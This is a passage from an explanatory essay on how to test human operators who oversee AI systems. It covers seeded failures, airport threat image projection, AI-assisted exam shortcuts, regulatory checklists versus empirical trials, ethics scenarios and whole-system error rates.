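Passing a test is evidence of competence only with the kind of failure tested. Peh and colleagues note from research on practical exams that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get. If a remote assistant relies on six functions of the software, testing 29 failures of each would take 174 trials. A company could run them over several days, or accept weaker evidence for the less dangerous functions.

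### Test images in live work

Waiting for real failures would take much longer. At the earlier rates of 100 requests a shift and one error per 1,000 requests, an assistant would need about 290 shifts to encounter 29 errors. Even then, the errors the assistant missed might go undiscovered.

Airports have the same problem, since screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button on suspecting a threat, and the system immediately reveals whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic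 Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

The best evidence that these scores reflect screeners' competence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed about 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

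A screener's score had to be based on about 100 threat images to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than one in ten. Buser and colleagues cite advice to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. By the standard formula, which fitted their data, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images and 0.9 about 390. The airport inserted a threat into 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check about 3,450 bags to see 100 threats.

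The scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners find. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images, and the results implied that 34% looked unrealistic. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating the chance that a real bomb gets through.

A robotaxi company could do something similar by putting recorded requests with known answers into the queue and discarding the replies. At the airport's rate, an assistant would answer 100 of them in about 35 shifts. The company would need to pause the test requests whenever real ones were waiting.

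Testing operators with frequent failures changes the behaviour being measured. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as large a share of targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and become less willing to report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A simulator test in which half of the cases are failures will therefore tend to overestimate both the detection rate and the false override rate on an ordinary shift.

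Airports insert test threats partly to keep screeners alert, so a good score may depend on the insertions continuing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. An employer who cares more about catching errors than measuring individuals might do as well with a second reviewer.

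### Testing people who use AI

A test of how well someone works with an AI assistant has an extra difficulty, because the candidate may paste the question into the assistant and send back its answer. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut the "AI floor". If a person would pass a question through their own skill with probability F, and the shortcut works with probability c, their chance of passing is

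P = c + (1 − c)F

Suppose a weak candidate would pass 20% of the time by skill alone and a strong one 60%. If the AI alone passes half the time, their pass rates with the AI become 60% and 80%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. For questions at about the candidate's level, a test with this 50% floor needs three times as many questions to be as precise as a test with no floor.

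Examiners can measure the floor before anyone takes the test by running the AI alone many times. They need 29 runs without a pass to show with 95% confidence that the floor is below 10%, by the same calculation as for seeded failures. The test that Peh and colleagues are developing uses only five runs per question. Even if none of them passes, five runs can show only that the floor is below 45%. Examiners must repeat the runs whenever the model changes.

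In about 700 trial runs, many familiar ways of making a question harder did not make it harder for the AI. For example, in all ten runs of one task, the AI noticed that two figures in the materials conflicted. It also corrected every error in a draft when it had the source document. A candidate could therefore pass a simple error-finding test by asking the AI to check the draft. That may be a sensible way to work, but it doesn't show that the candidate can judge whether the check was right.

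Two features of the test would suit the assessment of oversight operators. Its error-finding questions mix true but surprising statements with the planted errors, so candidates who distrust everything lose marks. Other questions separate candidates who made a mistake from those who never read what they approved. In these, the AI switches off after candidates submit their work, and they have to answer questions about what they submitted. An accurate description of wrong work counts as right, because the marker has already penalised the error elsewhere.

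A good average can hide a dangerous mistake, so leaking private information limits the score for the whole risk area. The test's developers graded 155 runs in which the AI's answer was submitted unchanged, and only one passed. That is encouraging, but all the candidates so far have been simulated, and the developers work for the institute that plans to sell the test. Nobody has yet compared the scores with people's job performance.

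### Checklists and practical trials

Regulators have to decide what evidence of good oversight to accept from a company. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two options under the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that operators have heard about automation bias, have been trained and have a stop button. Or the company could run an empirical test, in which operators monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the operators notice errors, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

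A checklist is cheap and easy to repeat, but a company could meet every item on it with operators who catch almost no errors. An empirical test measures whether operators catch errors, but specialists must design it and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often the company should repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. A small business may be unable to afford such testing.

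Langer and colleagues suggest running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, because a training certificate on file doesn't prove that an operator is competent. The possible harm would be a better basis for requiring a test. A company whose operators could let a vehicle hit a child should have to run an empirical test even if its records are complete. For a low-risk system, a checklist and a few seeded errors may be enough.

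Both methods need a standard set in advance. Langer and colleagues warn that without one, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Publishing a pass mark before the test, such as 29 catches out of 29 with a stated limit on false overrides, makes such a defence harder.

Tests of an operator's competence also have to resemble the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying largely on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A company that tests its reviewers on ten obvious errors in a quiet room will learn little about how they handle their 300th case of the day.

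### Assessing ethical judgement

Some of an operator's decisions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that a system cannot satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, so an examiner can't simply plant "unfair" outputs and count how many a reviewer catches.

Examiners often use scenarios to assess operators. A recruiter might read that hiring software has given low scores to three applicants who took parental leave, and that the manager wants the list finished by noon. The examiner can mark whether the recruiter asks for error rates by group, recognises which decisions belong to someone else, and knows where to report the problem. Examiners can agree on these points more easily than on a single correct verdict. If experienced examiners disagree about a scenario, it can still be useful for discussion but should not decide who passes.

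Tests of this kind generally predict job performance, according to research that Peh and colleagues cite, but candidates only choose between descriptions of actions. It is more doubtful whether the tests predict ethical conduct. Candidates risk nothing by writing "I would refuse to approve the list", and most can guess that the examiner wants this answer. At work, refusing may annoy a manager or lower a bonus. The professionals in the EU's hiring and lending experiments put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and a written test might not have revealed this.

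A more demanding test would put the conflict into a simulated shift. The recruiter would see a target of 60 applications an hour and a growing queue, with the parental-leave cases partway through it. The examiner would record whether the recruiter stopped to investigate. People may still behave better when they know someone is watching, so a pass is weak evidence of what they will do on an ordinary day. A failure is more informative, though it may be due as much to the target as to the recruiter. If most recruiters fail, the employer should change the target before retraining anyone.

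### Testing the whole arrangement

A safety system can be poor even when its operator is excellent. Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on whether the errors are ones people can detect, whether the operator can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A test of the operator mainly covers the second condition.

Suppose a robotaxi's software asks for help in 60% of the situations it would otherwise get wrong. An assistant is free in time for 90% of those requests and answers 95% of them correctly, and the software follows 98% of the correct answers. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the arrangement prevents only about 50% of the errors. Training that raised the assistants' accuracy to 99% would increase this to 52%, while software that asked for help in 80% of the situations would increase it to 67% with accuracy still at 95%.

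To measure how well the whole system performs, the company has to test the software, staffing and operators together, using deliberately introduced failures that the software may or may not flag. It should also compare the result with the software's performance alone. Research summarised by Peh and colleagues found that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but often worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

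A short trial can give the wrong answer because people change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with this change. They separate the effect of using an algorithm for the first time from the effect of becoming used to it. If an algorithm improves decisions by 10 points at first, but growing complacency later takes away 12, the lasting effect is a loss of 2 points, even though a one-day trial would show a gain.

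One proposed trial design gives some people the algorithm throughout, never gives it to others, and has the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the algorithm with those who never had it shows whether using it has weakened people's own skills, which is Bainbridge's concern. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. A company whose robotaxi software changes every few weeks would probably have to run shorter trials and repeat them after major updates.
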